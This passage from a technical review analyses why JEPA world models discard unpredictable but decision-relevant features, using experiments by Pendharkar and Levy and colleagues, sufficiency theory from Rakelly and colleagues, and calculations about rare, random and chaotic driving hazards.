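Collapse does not explain the loss. In the models that lost the patch, Pendharkar measured the latents' effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, at between 38 and 42, so the latents still carried plenty of information about something else. A small network was also used to estimate the mutual information between latent and bit, meaning how much the latent reduces uncertainty about the bit. The estimate was 0.00 nats out of a possible 0.69, so the bit was not merely hard for a linear probe to read.

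A second environment, a grid world with a drifting texture, gave the same 0.51 for the ordinary JEPA and 1.00 for the reward-grounded one. The effective rank there was only about 3, but reconstruction retained the bit perfectly at a rank of 3.3, so the rank is low because the images are simple.

### More room did not help

When Pendharkar increased the size of the latent from 16 to 1,024 numbers, the ordinary JEPA's accuracy rose only from 0.51 to 0.56. This seems odd at first, because the earlier arithmetic assumed limited room for features, while a latent of 1,024 numbers has more than enough room for an image of 144 pixels.

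A likely explanation is that the background can supply enough predictable features to fill a latent of any size. An encoder can compute the sine of a wave's phase, the sine of twice the phase, and so on. These functions are uncorrelated with one another and perfectly predictable. They satisfy VICReg's variance and covariance penalties without adding prediction error, so the encoder never needs the bit to fill a component. If this is right, a larger latent would not by itself preserve an unpredictable feature in richer scenes either, since these contain even more predictable features.

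### How much reward information is needed?

According to the abstract, reward labels on as few as 2% of transitions recover the feature. But at 2%, or 400 labelled transitions out of 20,000, probe accuracy was only 0.77, which means the probe still misread the bit almost one time in four. That accuracy is just above 0.75, Pendharkar's chosen threshold for counting a feature as kept. Accuracy reached 1.00 at 5%, or 1,000 labels.

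The method still needs few labels, but the task makes this easier. The bit decides the reward at every step, so every label is informative. If a hazard appeared in one transition in 10,000, then 400 randomly placed labels would include, on average, 0.04 examples of it. The study therefore shows that few labels are enough when the relevant feature is always visible, but not that they are enough for a rare danger.

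Actions can also carry the missing information. Inverse dynamics left the exogenous bit at 0.52 when the recorded actions were random. The bit reached 1.00 when the recorded agent usually chose the correct action, because the bit then helped predict the action. Pendharkar rightly treats this as a form of supervision, since someone who could see the bit had to choose the actions. Recordings of competent drivers might provide the same supervision, because drivers brake for hazards.

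### Is the result trivial?

Pendharkar argues that unpredictability and relevance are separate properties. A bit can be independent of its own past and still decide which action is best. The training loss pushes the model to ignore such a bit because it is unpredictable, and doesn't enforce keeping what the decision needs. In SwitchColor, a 32-by-32-pixel version of the environment, the ordinary JEPA recovered the bit perfectly at p = 1. The reward rule was the same at p = 0.5, so irrelevance can't explain why the model lost the bit there.

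The table shows that methods suited to dropping irrelevant distractors also drop the relevant patch. This answers a related objection, that earlier research had already shown how badly training without rewards handles exogenous features. That research concerned distractors, which a model should drop.

The reply is fair, though it makes the result less surprising than the paper suggests. The theory in the first section already implies that a JEPA should drop the patch at p = 0.5. The experiment is more valuable for showing that the JEPA loses the patch almost completely, that extra capacity does not fix this, and that a modest reward signal does.

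### A controllable patch disappears too

One part of the table does not fit the explanation. When the patch is controllable, the current bit and the action together determine the bit's next value, so a JEPA that receives the action could encode the bit without adding to its prediction error. Yet the JEPA given the action scored 0.51 on the controllable patches, no better than on the random one. This contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that every objective keeps a feature that is both controllable and relevant.

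The JEPA that also infers the action averaged 0.67, with one seed reaching 1.00 and the other two staying near chance. The patch is the only thing an action changes in these images, so the model needs the patch to infer the action. Since the loss explicitly rewards inferring the action, the two low scores probably reflect a failure of training rather than a flaw in the loss.

In both *MotionJEPA* and the two-ball experiment described earlier, LeWorldModel lost objects that the agent's actions moved. Zhu and colleagues found that the failure persisted when they added more white balls and when they replaced SIGReg with a newer regulariser, VISReg.

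Several things could explain the missing controllable patch. If an action flips the bit, the action and the bit help prediction only when combined, so training does little to make the encoder keep the bit until the predictor has learned to combine them. The background is an easier way to lower the loss from the start. Short training may also have contributed. *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* describes an early phase in which the prediction loss of a JEPA falls quickly while its features remain useless. It attributes this to taking targets from a moving average of the encoder, as Pendharkar does, which keeps the two encoders too close together. The high effective rank and the perfect score on a constant bit are some evidence against this account, since the models evidently learned something in 4,000 steps.

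Raising p makes the bit more predictable but also makes it change less often, so the test can't separate a preference for predictable features from a preference for slow ones. Setting p = 0 would separate them. The bit would alternate in every frame, so it would be perfectly predictable and change as often as possible. If a JEPA lost that bit too, unpredictability would not fully explain why it loses the bit at p = 0.5.

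The SwitchColor results also contain a discrepancy. An appendix gives the ordinary JEPA's accuracy at p = 0.5 as 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.13 over three seeds, but the test of latent sizes gives 0.52 for what appears to be the same configuration. Two seeds at 0.52 and one at 0.79 would produce the appendix's mean and standard deviation. This is only a guess at the individual runs, but if it is right, one of only three JEPAs trained in this condition kept the "lost" feature by the study's own threshold.

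The training loss still gives a JEPA a clear reason to drop the random patch. But because of these points, the experiment is stronger evidence that the feature is dropped than of why it is dropped.

### Which training signals are sufficient for control?

Five years earlier, *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) addressed the same question theoretically. It defines latents as sufficient if, whenever the encoder gives two states the same latent, every action has the same value in both states under every reward function being considered. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally afterwards. An agent that learns from sufficient latents can, in principle, find the best policy.

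They examine three objectives, written here for a single time step, with Z for the latent, A for the action and I for mutual information:

$$J_{\text{forward}} = I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)$$

$$J_{\text{state}} = I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t)$$

$$J_{\text{inverse}} = I(A_t; Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t)$$

The first resembles a JEPA that receives the action, the second a JEPA without actions, and the third inverse dynamics. Rakelly and colleagues prove that only the first is sufficient for all reward functions. The proofs assume that the data covers every state and that training finds the best possible latent, so an objective that fails under these favourable conditions will also fail under realistic ones.

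Rakelly (2022), in *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?*, an article based on the paper, explains the failure of the third objective with a traffic light. A car approaches a light that is red or green and can either stop or go. The reward arrives one step later, for stopping at red or going on green. Now suppose the encoder leaves out the colour, so that both approaches have the same latent. If the recorded actions are evenly split, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the action before the next state is known. The next state shows whether the car stopped or moved on, which removes that uncertainty:

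$$J_{\text{inverse}} = H(A_t \mid Z_t) - H(A_t \mid Z_t, Z_{t+1}) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

With two actions, no latent can score more than 1 bit, so encoding the colour would not raise the score. But without the colour, an agent that relies on this latent can't tell which action will earn the reward. Requiring the latent to predict the immediate reward does not help, because the rewards are the same at both approaches and differ only afterwards.

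The second objective fails for another reason. When the recorded actions are random, two places can lead to the same set of next places with the same probabilities, even though turning left is correct in one and wrong in the other. The objective allows the encoder to merge them. In the paper's four-state example, the resulting policy earned half the best possible return.

### Why the forward objective can still lose the patch

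It seems strange that a JEPA given the action should lose a relevant bit if the forward objective is sufficient. Training failure is one possible reason, and the reward is another. Adding a fresh coin toss to the latent adds 1 bit to the uncertainty about the next latent and 1 bit to the uncertainty that remains once the present latent and action are known. These changes cancel, so the coin toss doesn't change the value of the forward objective. Rakelly and colleagues note that a latent can maximise this objective and still discard independent noise.

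This is harmless in their setting because the reward is a function of the state, so a coin toss that affects no later state can't affect any later reward. The theorem doesn't cover Pendharkar's environment, where the reward depends on whether the action matches the bit and no later image records whether it did.

The theorem would cover this example with one small change: a second patch that lit up after every correct action. The first patch and the action would together determine the second patch exactly, but neither alone would give any information about it. A latent that kept both patches would carry 1 more bit of forward information than a latent that kept only one. Many real hazards resemble this altered example, because a collision is visible in the frames that follow. Levy and colleagues have since found experimentally that a JEPA can retain a random signal that helps to predict something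 else.

Even then, a practical JEPA penalises encoding a coin toss, while the forward objective does not, because the JEPA's regulariser fixes the spread of the latents.

Rakelly and colleagues also tested trained networks on a video game called Catcher, in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They trained each encoder on recordings of random play, froze it, and then trained an agent on its latents. Inverse dynamics encoded the fruit's position poorly, and agents that used its latents learned more slowly and scored lower. The forward objective preserved information about the fruit's position, and its advantage over inverse dynamics grew when the team placed random coloured circles in the background. The game shows that ignoring what the agent can't control can hurt performance, but because the fruit falls predictably, it doesn't test the effect of ignoring unpredictable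 features.

Later papers disagree about how much prediction guarantees, mostly because they differ on what the latent should predict. Huang argues that a latent is enough for optimal control if, for any sequence of actions, it determines the distribution of all future *task variables*. That is true almost by definition, but a JEPA's loss does not include task variables, so Huang has to assume that training preserves the information they depend on. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026), by contrast, states that a latent can be sufficient for predicting observations but insufficient for control. Two situations can lead to the same observations but require different actions if the reward differs, as with the corner patch.

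### Evidence from large pretrained encoders

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test on a large pretrained encoder such as V-JEPA 2. Pendharkar names V-JEPA 2-AC as a natural next system to test but does not claim that it has this fault. Levy and colleagues, who used collages of small photographs and a latent of three numbers, also leave large systems trained on natural data to future work.

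The closest evidence comes from studies of other questions. Assran and colleagues trained a decoder to turn V-JEPA 2's latents into pictures and report that the encoder "captures the salient parts of the scene necessary for vision-based control". The pictures show a robot arm, a cup and a shelf in a laboratory. The model correctly predicted that the cup would move with a closed gripper and stay put with an open one, although it placed the cup slightly too low by the end. This is good evidence that the latents represent the objects in a simple manipulation task, but nothing in the scene changes at random in a way that should alter the robot's next action.

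Two other studies train probes on frozen video models. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) compares V-JEPA 2 with VideoMAE V2, which learns by reconstructing hidden pixels, and looks for physical and motion variables at each layer. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) makes a similar comparison and includes a video generator. Both test whether the models represent the regularities of the physical world, which a predictive loss should favour. A model that scores well on motion may still fail to represent a signal that changes without warning.

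Kim warns against treating probe accuracy as evidence of planning ability, because a latent can contain information that does not affect how a planner compares actions. If a sufficiently powerful probe fails to find the feature, the result is more conclusive, because no planner can use information that is missing from the latent.

V-JEPA 2 might still do better than the toy models. Its training hides the same regions of the picture in every frame of a clip, so the model can't copy the colour of a hidden traffic light from another frame. But it may be able to infer the colour from cars stopping or moving off elsewhere in the picture. Pendharkar's random bit doesn't affect the rest of the image, so it offers no such clue, and neither does a warning lamp whose flashing has no visible effect elsewhere in the clip.

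## When does the encoder keep something it cannot predict?

Suppose a cyclist is waiting at a traffic light that shows red or green at random in each new observation. Nothing predicts the light's next colour, so an encoder that keeps the colour adds to the prediction error. But the present colour does predict whether the cyclist will ride or stop, so an encoder that keeps the cyclist and drops the light makes an error about the cyclist instead. Levy and colleagues start from this puzzle in *Predictive Closure* and argue that a JEPA can keep an unpredictable feature if that feature helps to predict others in the latent.

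Earlier accounts mostly consider one feature at a time. Karmann and colleagues describe JEPAs as biased towards slow features, Pendharkar describes them as discarding unpredictable ones, and Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, assume that features do not mix. All of these accounts imply that the random light should disappear from the latent. But a JEPA's encoder determines both what the predictor has to predict and what information it can use. The light's colour is useful only if the cyclist is in the latent, and the cyclist is predictable only if the colour is there too, so judging the two features separately makes little sense.

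### From prediction error to sets of features

Levy and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns each observation a number, such as the cyclist's speed. A latent represents the feature if another function can recover that number from the latent without relying on tiny differences.

In their derivation, they assume that the regulariser works perfectly, so the latents of every encoder under comparison have the same Gaussian distribution. This fixes the latent's entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to specify its value at a given numerical precision. They also assume that the observation contains more information than this, so the encoder has to leave something out. A set of features is feasible if some encoder can represent all of them and their joint entropy equals the latent's entropy.

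The next step connects prediction error to mutual information. Let Z_t be the latent at time t and k its number of components. Levy and colleagues assume that the predictor's errors are Gaussian, with the same variance σ in every component. The lowest achievable squared error is then kσ, and the mutual information between successive latents is

$$I(Z_t; Z_{t+1}) = H(P) - \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma) - c$$

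Here P is the distribution that the regulariser enforces, H(P) is its entropy, and c corrects for rounding. Only σ differs between encoders, so the encoder with the lowest prediction error is also the one whose current latent carries the most information about the next one.

Finally, the latent and the complete set of features it represents determine each other, so they carry the same information. An ideally trained encoder therefore represents the set

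$$S^* \in \arg\max_{S\ \text{feasible}} I(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S))$$

where Y_t(S) stands for the values at time t of the features in S. The quantity on the right is the predictive information of the set. Levy and colleagues call the winning set the predictive closure, because its present values come as close as possible to determining its own next values.

The older view holds as a special case. If features evolve independently, the predictive information of a set is the sum of the information each feature carries about its own future. If the features also take up equal room, the encoder can rank them by their own predictability and keep as many as fit. If their sizes differ, the choice becomes a knapsack problem, in which each feature still has a fixed value and a fixed size. Once features help to predict one another, a feature's value depends on which others the encoder keeps.

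### What an unpredictable feature costs and saves

Write X for the whole current observation, and Y and Y′ for the present and next values of the features in a set. Levy and colleagues show that, among feasible sets, maximising predictive information is the same as minimising

$$H(Y' \mid X) + I(X;\, Y' \mid Y)$$

The first term is the set's aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even for someone who sees the whole observation. The second, called predictive leakage, is the information about the next values that is visible in the observation but missing from the set. An encoder that keeps the cyclist and omits the light has leakage, because the camera image shows how the cyclist will move and the latent does not.

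A small example, with calculated rather than measured figures, shows how the terms trade off. Suppose the latent has room for two bits and the scene has four one-bit features: a light, a cyclist and two flags. At every step, the light is green with probability 0.5, independently of earlier steps. The cyclist rides in the next observation exactly when the light is green in the current one. Each flag points left or right and keeps its direction from one step to the next with probability 0.85.

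| Features kept | Aleatoric uncertainty (bits) | Predictive leakage (bits) | Sum | Predictive information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flags | 1.22 | 0 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| Cyclist and one flag | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |
| Light and one flag | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.39 |
| Light and cyclist | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Neither the light nor the cyclist helps predict its own next value, so ranking features individually would put both last and keep the flags. As a pair, however, they rank above the flags. The light adds a bit of aleatoric uncertainty but removes a bit of leakage, which Levy and colleagues call cross-subsidisation.

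In the same example, the subsidy protects the light from being dropped by itself, but the encoder can still drop both the light and the cyclist in favour of duller features that are easier to predict. This limit matters for hazards. The light's next colour is always uncertain by one bit, so no set that contains the light can have a sum below 1. If the flags kept their direction with a probability above about 0.89, the encoder would keep them instead of the light and the cyclist.

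### A light that picks the next change

Levy and colleagues tested the theory on collages of photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small images. They used SIGReg and a latent of only three numbers, so that even these simple scenes would exceed its capacity. For the three experiments on selection, they trained each configuration with three random seeds and probed the frozen latents on photographs that were not used in training.

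In the light experiment, each frame shows two photographs and a light, which is a small patch with two possible colours. At every step, a new photograph replaces one of the two. With probability q, the light's current colour determines which one is replaced; otherwise, a fair coin toss does. The next colour is always a fresh coin toss, so the light is equally unpredictable at every q. Each photograph also survives half the time regardless of q, so changing q changes only how useful the light is for predicting which photograph will be replaced.

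The light identifies the photograph about to be replaced with probability q + (1 − q)/2, or (1 + q)/2. If the latent keeps the photographs' identities, the light therefore contributes

$$1 - H\!\left(\frac{1+q}{2}\right) \text{ bits}$$

where H is binary entropy, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with the given probability. The light takes up one bit of capacity whatever q is. The values below are again arithmetic, based on the rules of the experiment.

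| q | Chance that the light identifies the change | Bits contributed | Bits of capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the benefit comes when a warning sign is almost always right. If a sign is right three times out of four, its benefit is less than a fifth of the capacity it takes up, so an encoder with limited capacity gains little from keeping a moderately reliable sign.

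The probe read the light more accurately as q increased, as the theory predicts. To check that the models had learned to predict, Levy and colleagues compared each predicted latent at q = 1 with the latents of the true next frame and an impossible next frame. The prediction was closer to the true frame's latent 77% of the time, against 50% when they shuffled the predictions. A linear model of training, like the one Littwin and colleagues analysed, could not capture this case, because the colour helps only in combination with the photographs already on display.

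The table gives an upper limit on how much the light contributed. The latent's three numbers probably cannot hold the exact identity of two photographs. If the latent held one coarse yes-or-no property of each, a new photograph would often share the old one's value, and the change would go undetected. If half of all photographs had each property, the light would contribute 0.5 bits at q = 1 instead of 1.

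### When one set displaces another

The second, more surprising prediction is that a feature can disappear from the latent although nothing about it has changed. Levy and colleagues placed four photographs in a square and grouped them into two pairs, A with B and C with D. Each photograph could be copied to its partner's position in the next frame; otherwise, a new photograph appeared there. They fixed the copying probabilities for A and B at 0.6 and 1, an average of 0.80. For the other pair, they fixed the probability from D to C at 0.9 and raised the probability from C to D from 0.60 to 1, which raised the pair's average from 0.75 to 0.95.

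At the bottom of this range the latent represented A and B better, and at the top it represented C and D better. The switch occurred in all three runs and at all three regulariser weights that the team tried. Neither pair carries any information about the other, so competition alone explains why A and B became less well represented. Levy and colleagues conclude that adding sensors that follow some independent, highly predictable process could push features of the original observations out of the latent. An engineer who checked that a model represented pedestrians would have to check again after adding such a sensor.

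The third experiment enlarged one of the competing groups. A and B copied each other with probability 0.85, while the other group formed a cycle of 2, 4, 8 or 16 photographs, each of which could be copied to the next position. The average copying probability in the cycle was 0.93 at every size. Probe accuracy on the cycle's photographs fell each time the cycle grew, and at 16 the latent represented A and B better than the cycle's photographs, although A and B were each harder to predict.

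This is because copying helps only if the latent holds both linked photographs. A latent with room for two photographs can hold both links of a two-photograph cycle, but only one link of a longer cycle. The copying probabilities add up to 1.70 for A and B, and to at most 0.96 for two neighbours in the long cycle. By this rough count, the switch should already have come at four photographs, but at the intermediate sizes the three runs disagreed about which group was better represented. The latent may have held a few coarse properties of many photographs instead of two whole photographs.

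This result is the weakest of the three. At the smallest regulariser weight, the switch occurred in only one of three runs. The photographs in the cycle also had to shrink as their number grew, from 90 pixels across to 32, which may have made them harder to recognise. The team had used the first run when choosing the configuration, so only the other two runs are independent checks.

### Why Pendharkar's patch disappeared

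The theory can explain why Pendharkar's JEPA lost the random patch, which is like the light at q = 0. The patch's next value added one bit of aleatoric uncertainty, and its present value removed no leakage because the patch had no effect on the rest of the image.

The two experiments also differ in what else the encoder could keep instead of the unpredictable feature. In the light experiment, a random new photograph arrived at every step, so every informative set carried some aleatoric uncertainty, and the light could be useful enough to keep. Pendharkar's background was entirely predictable. If it had enough detail to fill the latent, a set made up only of background would have a sum of zero, and the encoder would drop the patch even if the patch predicted something else. Neither study combined a useful random signal with a fully predictable background, although ordinary video from a fixed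 camera probably contains both.

One of Pendharkar's results does not fit this account well. In the grid world, a JEPA that also received random actions recovered the unpredictable bit with a mean accuracy of 0.61 (standard deviation 0.08 over three seeds). Pendharkar suggests that in some runs the actions happened to carry information about the bit. But over 20,000 random transitions, a chance correlation would typically be less than 0.01, which seems too small to explain the result.

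### Which warning signs would survive

The theory implies that the latent can retain a warning sign if the sign's effects are visible in later observations, the latent represents those effects, and they appear within the model's prediction horizon.

Visibility excludes anything that matters only because it affects the agent's own payoff. Consider a temporary speed-limit sign that other drivers ignore. A driver who misses it gets a fine in the post, but the camera records the same road and traffic either way, so the sign would remove no leakage. A larger fine would not change this, because predictive information contains no term for reward. A patch of ice is different because a car that drives onto it may slide, which the camera would record.

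Whether the encoder keeps the warning light depends on whether it also represents the features the light helps predict, such as the cyclist. If the encoder drops the cyclist to make room for building façades, the light no longer improves predictions of the cyclist, so the encoder will probably drop it too. A probe that finds the cyclist is therefore indirect evidence that the encoder kept the light. This evidence is fairly weak, since an encoder can keep the cyclist without the light and accept less accurate predictions.

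The prediction interval affects both how hard a signal is to predict and how much it helps predict other things. A real traffic light is far more predictable than a coin toss from one video frame to the next. If it changes every 30 seconds on average and the camera records 10 frames a second, the chance of a change between frames is 1 in 300, which gives about 0.03 bits of uncertainty. Keeping the colour therefore adds very little uncertainty to the representation. For a model that predicts half a minute ahead, the next colour is much harder to predict, and the present one is little help in predicting what the cyclist will be doing by then. A lamp that flashes once, an hour before a boiler fails, has no visible effect in the next frame, but the encoder could keep a lamp that stays lit because its current state helps predict its next one.

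When the predictor also receives the agent's action, Levy and colleagues show that both terms of the sum should be calculated with that action already known. Suppose the recorded driver always brakes at a red light. The predictor can then infer from the brake command that the car will slow down. The light's colour adds nothing to that prediction, so the encoder has reason to keep it only if it helps predict other road users. The formula also suggests that giving the predictor the action favours features that the agent affects. Levy and colleagues tried a related form of steering with a photograph in place of the action, but they have not tested real actions.

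### Does the result depend on Gaussian errors?

The theory equates low squared error with high mutual information, which is exact only if the prediction errors are Gaussian and equally large in every direction. Without that assumption, Levy and colleagues prove only that lowering the prediction error raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

A latent that contains a random light along with predictable features violates the assumption, since nearly all of its error lies in one direction. For example, two latents might each have two components of variance 1. In the even latent, the error variance is 0.45 for both components. In the uneven latent, it is 0.01 for one component and 0.99 for the other, as it would be for a highly predictable feature next to an almost random one. The total errors are 0.90 and 1.00, so training favours the even latent. But if the components are Gaussian, the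 mutual information is only 1.15 bits for the even latent and 3.33 bits for the uneven one. Squared error can thus penalise a set with one unpredictable member even when that set is better according to the theory.

The encoder can still keep the light if we measure squared error directly. Suppose each of the latent's three components tracks either the light or some property of one photograph, and each has variance 1. A photograph survives half the time, so without the light the best prediction leaves an error of 0.75 per component, or 2.25 in total. Using one component for the light adds an error of 1 but lowers the error of the other two to 0.75 − q²/4 each. The total is then 2.5 − q²/2, which is below 2.25 when q exceeds about 0.71. At q = 1 the total is 2.0, so keeping the light gives the lower error, and the experiment's result does not depend on Gaussian errors.

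This calculation adds a condition that the count in bits does not show. The light contributes at most one bit however many components it affects, but its saving in squared error grows with their number. With only one other component to help, it could at best break even. A warning whose effects change much of the latent is therefore safer than one that predicts a single detail, even if the detail is a child's position. (The real encoder need not give the light a component of its own. It could store the colour as a small shift in a component that already tracks something else, at a much lower cost in squared error. A probe might find so faint a trace, but it would hardly alter the distances that a planner compares.)

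*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) also supports parts of the argument, under different assumptions. It proves that prediction with a Gaussian regulariser recovers the variables that generate the observations, up to a linear transformation. The proof assumes that those variables change with additive noise and keep the same overall distribution over time. The exact guarantee holds only for Gaussian variables, so it does not cover a light with two colours. The paper also proves an approximate version that weakens gradually.

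*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. It replaces the usual regulariser with a penalty on the overlap between a prediction and the latents of unrelated observations. For each action, the paper arranges the probabilities of moving from one observation to another in a matrix, and proves that minimising the resulting loss amounts to approximating that matrix with a limited number of patterns. The patterns describe whole observations, which agrees with the view that features are selected jointly. But the proof seems to need a predictor that can recover from the latent all the information the current observation carries about the next one. An encoder that has dropped the light breaks that condition. The paper's guarantee for plans of several steps also assumes that each observation and action determine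 the next observation, which rules out a random light.

### Does training find the best set?

The theory describes an ideally trained encoder, but real training can produce a different one. In Pong, LeWorldModel's encoder did not retain the ball, although its latent had 192 numbers and the game's state has only six. Levy and colleagues attribute this to the ball's speed, because the next value of a feature that moves far in one step is less certain, given its present value, than that of a score that rarely changes. But LeWorldModel's predictor receives several past latents, from which it could infer the ball's velocity. In a deterministic game, the ball then need not add any uncertainty, so the explanation fails.

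The assumption of fixed entropy is also doubtful here. A smooth function of six numbers cannot fill 192 dimensions with independent Gaussian values, so the encoder could not have satisfied SIGReg fully. The regulariser therefore does not set a fixed capacity that every encoder uses up, and without that the comparison between feasible sets is no longer justified.

Karmann and colleagues tested this more directly by training a version of LeWorldModel that applies SIGReg to latents pooled from all time steps, instead of to each step separately. An encoder whose latents have the right distribution at every step satisfies both versions, so the two should favour the same features under the theory's assumptions. After tuning, the probe error for the ball was 0.012 with pooling and 0.163 without it, where 1 is no better than guessing the average. For the dinosaur in Dino, the error was 0.002 with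 pooling and 0.751 without it. The way training works on limited batches of data evidently affects which features the encoder keeps.

The theory also has trouble with features that the agent controls. Pendharkar's JEPA lost the controllable patch even when it received the action, although keeping the patch would have added no prediction error. The same is true of a fully predictable background, and the theory does not determine which of the two the encoder keeps. In the two-ball result of Zhu and colleagues, the latent followed the ball that the agent could not move, which is the opposite of what Levy and colleagues expect from a predictor that receives actions.

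In theory, the regulariser's weight would have no effect on the choice of features if every encoder matched the Gaussian distribution exactly. Yet even in the paper's own light experiment, a larger weight made the probe's improvement with q smaller. The probe improved with q at every weight tested, but the size of the improvement depended on a setting that engineers usually choose for other reasons.

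## Which rare, random or chaotic hazards look like noise to such a model?

Unpredictable hazards can be random, rare or chaotic. A crate falling off a lorry is random when nothing in the camera image shows when it will fall. A deer running across a city street is rare because the training videos contain almost no deer. A thunderstorm over the road is chaotic because it depends on small differences in the air some hours earlier. More data would help a model with the deer but not with the crate, and finer measurement would help slightly with the storm. Many real hazards are of more than one kind, but a JEPA may lose information about each kind for a different reason.

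### Random hazards: when they start and how long they last

Let h be 1 while the crate is on the road and 0 otherwise. At each step the crate appears with probability a if it is absent, and disappears with probability b if it is present:

$$P(h_{t+1}=1 \mid h_t=0)=a, \qquad P(h_{t+1}=0 \mid h_t=1)=b$$

The best forecast of the next value is a when the road is clear and 1 − b when it isn't. These forecasts differ by 1 − a − b, which is also the correlation between successive values, so the present value explains (1 − a − b)² of the variance of the next one. A latent component that tracks the crate, with its variance held at 1, adds the remaining 1 − (1 − a − b)² to the prediction error. In the table, a is 0.001.

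| b | Average duration (steps) | Share of time present | Variance explained | Added prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.1% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

These figures are calculated for an isolated feature, not measured. Whether an encoder keeps information about the crate also depends on what else the crate helps to predict and which other features compete with it for space in the representation, as the previous section explained.

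In every row, the hazard has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of starting at each step. An encoder that keeps the crate can't forecast its fall, but it can signal the crate's presence to the planner. Keeping the crate adds almost no prediction error when it stays for 100 steps, but adds the component's full variance when it is visible for only one. That difference may not reflect how much a hazard matters to a driver, who should brake for a child visible for a single frame between two parked vans.

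As with the traffic light in the previous section, the crate's predictability depends on how long it stays relative to the prediction interval. After n steps the correlation is (1 − a − b)ⁿ. For the crate that stays 100 steps on average, the present value explains 80% of the variance 10 steps ahead, 33% at 50 steps and 11% at 100.

Ruiz-Morales, Vanoost and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, give a theoretical reason to expect JEPAs to keep lasting conditions. They consider a system with several regimes, or ways of behaving, and assume that it never leaves the regime it starts in. For a linear predictor M and a prediction interval Δ, they split the loss into two parts:

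$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M f(x_t) - \bar f(x_t)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar f(x_t) - f(x_{t+\Delta})\rVert^2$$

Here f̄(x_t) is the average future latent, given the present observations x_t. The left-hand part is the predictor's error about that average, which training can remove. The right-hand part is the scatter of actual outcomes around the average, which no predictor can remove, much like ν in the bound of Zhang and colleagues. A feature that equals 1 in one regime and 0 in the others never changes, so both parts are zero. (They are also zero for a collapsed encoder, so the theorem shows only that regime indicators are among the best features.)

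The crate is a regime that the system can enter and leave. For a component of variance 1 that tracks it, the scatter is 1 − (1 − a − b)², shown in the last column of the table. The theorem describes the limit where a and b are both zero, and the table shows how fast the advantage shrinks as they move away from zero.

One of the 18 artificial regimes in the test data is a signal with sparse pulses at random places. A latent that identifies this regime encodes that pulses occur, but it may not encode whether one is occurring now. Similarly, a driving model could represent a street as one where children play without representing a child who is there now.

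Experiments on simulated fluids provide some evidence that JEPAs represent lasting conditions well. In *Representation Learning for Spatiotemporal Physical Systems*, Qu, Morel and colleagues (2026) trained two models on three physical systems: a JEPA, trained with VICReg, and VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels. They used the frozen latents to estimate the constants that govern each simulation, such as the Reynolds number, which helps to determine whether a flow becomes turbulent. The JEPA's mean squared error was lower on all three systems (0.079 against 0.160, 0.38 against 0.67, and 0.13 against 0.18). But these constants stay fixed throughout a run, so the JEPA's latents may capture that a flow is prone to eddies without representing the eddy that is forming.

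### Rare hazards: frequency against harm

A training loss is an average over examples, so it weights an event by how often it occurs and ignores the harm that follows from missing it. The numbers below are invented, but their proportions are plausible for driving.

| Detail | Share of frames | Squared error if missed | Contribution to average loss | Harm if missed | Contribution to average harm |
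|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving shadow | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Car changing lane | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Deer on the road | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The loss weights the shadow 10,000 times as heavily as the deer. But the deer accounts for ten times as much harm as the lane change, and the shadow accounts for none.

Reconstruction objectives average in the same way, so rarity is a problem for them too. But the recorded frame contains the deer, so a reconstruction model's loss increases slightly each time it leaves the deer out. Leaving the deer out of a JEPA's prediction adds no loss if the target latents omit it too.

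Rarity alone does not make a feature unpredictable. In the calculation for the crate, lowering a from one in a thousand to one in a million leaves the explained variance at 0.98 if b stays at 0.01. In the theory of Levy and colleagues, a yes-or-no feature present in one frame in 10,000 carries at most 0.0015 bits, so it can add very little predictive information but takes up equally little room. In principle, an ideally trained encoder could keep a rare hazard that lasts.

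The regularisers make this harder in practice. Suppose the encoder gives such a feature its own component, and each training batch contains 1,024 independently drawn frames. About 90% of batches will contain no example of the feature, so the component will be constant in them and VICReg's variance penalty will apply in full. SIGReg penalises the component because its values don't follow a standard bell curve. To have an overall variance of 1, the component must sit near zero in ordinary frames and jump to about 100 when the hazard appears, but a standard bell curve produces values beyond 5 less than once in a million draws. An encoder can avoid either penalty more easily by omitting the hazard, or by storing it as the kind of small shift described in the previous section, which hardly affects planning.

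This is an inference from the formulas, but related experiments are consistent with it. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied methods that train an encoder to give similar latents to different views of the same photograph. They proved that the penalties in VICReg and several related methods, including SimCLR under extra assumptions, favour features that divide the data into groups of roughly equal size. These methods penalise features that divide the data unevenly, even informative ones.

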